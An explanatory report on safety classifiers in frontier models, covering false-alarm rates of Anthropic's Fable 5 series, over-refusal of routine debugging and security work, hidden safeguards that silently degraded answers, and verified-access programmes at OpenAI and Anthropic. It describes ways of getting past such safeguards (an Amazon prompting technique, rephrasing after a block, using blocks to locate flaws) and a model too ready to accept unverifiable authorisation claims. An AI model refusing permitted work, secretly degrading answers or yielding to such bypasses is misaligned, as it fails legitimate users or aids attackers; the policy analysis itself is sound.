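A blocked user of Fable 5 usually gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal, which makes a false alarm less disruptive. But Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that it could reproduce nearly 80% of a set of known software flaws without them, and 1% with them. A defender who wants to reproduce a flaw to test a patch may therefore get little help from either model.

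### The record of Fable 5 and its successors

At the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Its earlier classifiers for weapons questions refused far less, at most 0.073% of queries, although a session can contain many queries and the new classifiers cover more topics. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, a rate of 5% would mean 500 interrupted sessions for each harmful one. Not all of the interrupted harmless sessions would be classifier errors, because Anthropic deliberately diverted most biology and chemistry questions, whoever asked them.

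Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended access for everyone.

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic classes debugging as benign in its own rules. The company had found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The stricter classifier therefore made routine work harder for ordinary programmers to block something that attackers could get from other models.

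Anthropic later eased some of these restrictions. In August, it updated its biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests. Fable 5.1, released in September, let every user search source code for vulnerabilities. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic measured the effect on defensive work by sampling cybersecurity traffic from two older models and having a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks.

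Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports a larger change with Fable 5.2 in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks. Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests no longer blocked were probably harmless. A weaker classifier would also block less, but Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

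These figures all come from Anthropic. Outside testers ran into the safeguards when they tried to measure Fable 5's abilities. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, taking it from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 would presumably have answered many of the diverted questions correctly, so a fall this large suggests that the test counted blocked questions as wrong.

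On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple weighted average, the safeguards affected roughly 15% of the tasks, well above 5%. But difficult test tasks aren't typical of what users ask, so neither test gives a false positive rate for everyday coding.

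### What defenders object to

False alarms affect security work most because it resembles an attack. In *The safety penalty*, a post for the Cisco Talos security team, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper defenders responding to attacks, while attackers work without such constraints. Bianco wants security teams to depend less on tools that a provider can restrict.

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a product engineer, describes a smaller case. The engineer asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product, and it found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then interrupted the work. Claude offered an older model as a substitute, but that model had also resisted such work. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, which demonstrated the problem, helped fix it and checked the fix. In this case, the block delayed a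 repair but did not prevent access to the capability, because anyone can download GLM 5.3's weights.

Hidden safeguards make false alarms harder to correct, because users can't complain about a block they don't know about and may conclude that the model is bad at the task. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards for requests about training advanced AI models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how they silently reduced the quality of the answers. After a backlash, Anthropic made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible for these requests too. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It apologised and called hiding them the wrong trade-off.

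### When a block reveals a flaw

When a safeguard meant to keep a model from helping attackers visibly blocks it, the block can also point defenders to a problem they can act on. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike introduced this as "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery" in *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*. If a model reviews a file normally but a guard stops it at one function, that function may contain an exploitable flaw.

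How much a block reveals depends on how often the guard also blocks safe code. Suppose that 10% of the functions in a project have a serious flaw, and that the guard interrupts the review of 60% of the flawed functions and 5% of the sound ones. The probability that a blocked function is flawed is:

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

With a larger safety margin that also blocked 20% of the sound functions, the probability would fall to 25%. That is still more than double the initial 10%, so a blocked function would be worth a closer look.

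An attacker reviewing someone else's public code can also see which function the guard blocks. The guard withholds the details of the flaw but may reveal where to search, and the attacker can then examine that function with an unrestricted model. Blocking the whole file instead would reveal less but would interrupt more legitimate work.

### Checking the user where the code can't settle it

If a share q of the people who want a program would misuse it, any check that looks only at the code has an error rate of at least min(q, 1 − q). Verified access avoids this limit by adding evidence about the user. A penetration tester and a criminal may need the same program, but the tester can show who employs them, which is harder to fake than a claim in a prompt.

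OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) argued that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone planning to repair the code or to attack it. OpenAI conceded that restrictions had made good-faith work harder, and began a trial that gave verified users fewer restrictions.

By May, the programme had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same request differ between them. In one example, a user asks for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or the conversation is blocked, while a verified user gets the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even for the verified user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber,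 which OpenAI reserves for more closely vetted users, writes a program for attacking the live site and tests it on the local vulnerable server.

The ordinary block message suggests that users who think the block is wrong "try rephrasing your request". This may help an honest user who worded a request badly, but it gives an attacker the same advice. Verification doesn't have this weakness, because rewording a request doesn't change who is asking.

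Giving verified users more access creates a different weakness, since a thief who takes over a verified account gets its privileges. OpenAI therefore requires individuals with access to its most permissive models to use logins that resist phishing. Organisations can instead confirm that their own login systems resist phishing. Verified users are still prohibited from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation.

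In August, OpenAI reorganised its Daybreak programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more advanced and offensive testing. With the classifiers removed for Blue users, GPT-5.6 Sol still completed only 2.0% of a set of sensitive requests, because the model's own refusals remained. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that, of the models available through Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests and the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Removing the classifiers was therefore not enough to serve verified professionals, who also needed a separately trained model. Such a model makes a mistaken approval more serious, because an impostor in the Red tier would meet few refusals.

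Anthropic's equivalent is its Cyber Verification Program. Approved organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged the programme with Project Glasswing, its scheme for selected cyber defenders, into three tiers of access. A separate programme verifies life sciences researchers.

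There is good reason to carry out this verification outside the conversation. A model that tends to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation is poorly suited to deciding who should have access, and in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Any customer on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it without joining the verification programme. The product limits what users can do with the model, so it relies less on knowing who they are.

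### Objections to verified access

Delay is the most practical objection. According to techtipsy, applicants to Anthropic's programme wait several business days for an answer, which is too long for someone whose systems are under attack. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that responders at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had been unable to use frontier models during a security incident. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue solves this problem. It can for organisations that apply in advance, but a small company may not think of applying until something has gone wrong.

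Privacy is another concern. techtipsy objects to handing over an identity card or passport, and to giving up any exemption from data retention. Such an exemption matters to companies with trade secrets in their code. Anthropic uses the retained data to find attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false alarms. It has promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers still have to trust the company to store the data safely.

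Some legitimate users will fail verification or never apply. An independent researcher or a student may have no employer to vouch for them, and techtipsy points out that an applicant can be refused permission to protect their own service. OpenAI expects to broaden access as its verification improves. Until then, general access matters more to these users than any special tier. Fable 5.1's rule on source code helped them without requiring identification, although techtipsy's complaint in November shows that problems remained.

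The most serious objection is that criminals can avoid these restrictions by using open-weight models, which they can run themselves and modify to remove refusals. If so, the restrictions mainly burden people who follow the rules. OpenAI said in February that it expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. It concluded that defenders should get its best models first. That conclusion supports fast and generous verification, but it doesn't justify restricting unverified defenders.

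Anthropic's better answer to this objection is its rule of restricting only the vulnerability searches that other widely available models can't perform. Under that rule, a block withholds something an attacker can't easily get elsewhere, so the objection weakens as the restricted model gets further ahead of open models. The objection is strongest for routine work such as techtipsy's one-line fix, which an open model completed without difficulty. A provider that followed the rule closely would have to keep testing open models and lift its restrictions as they caught up.
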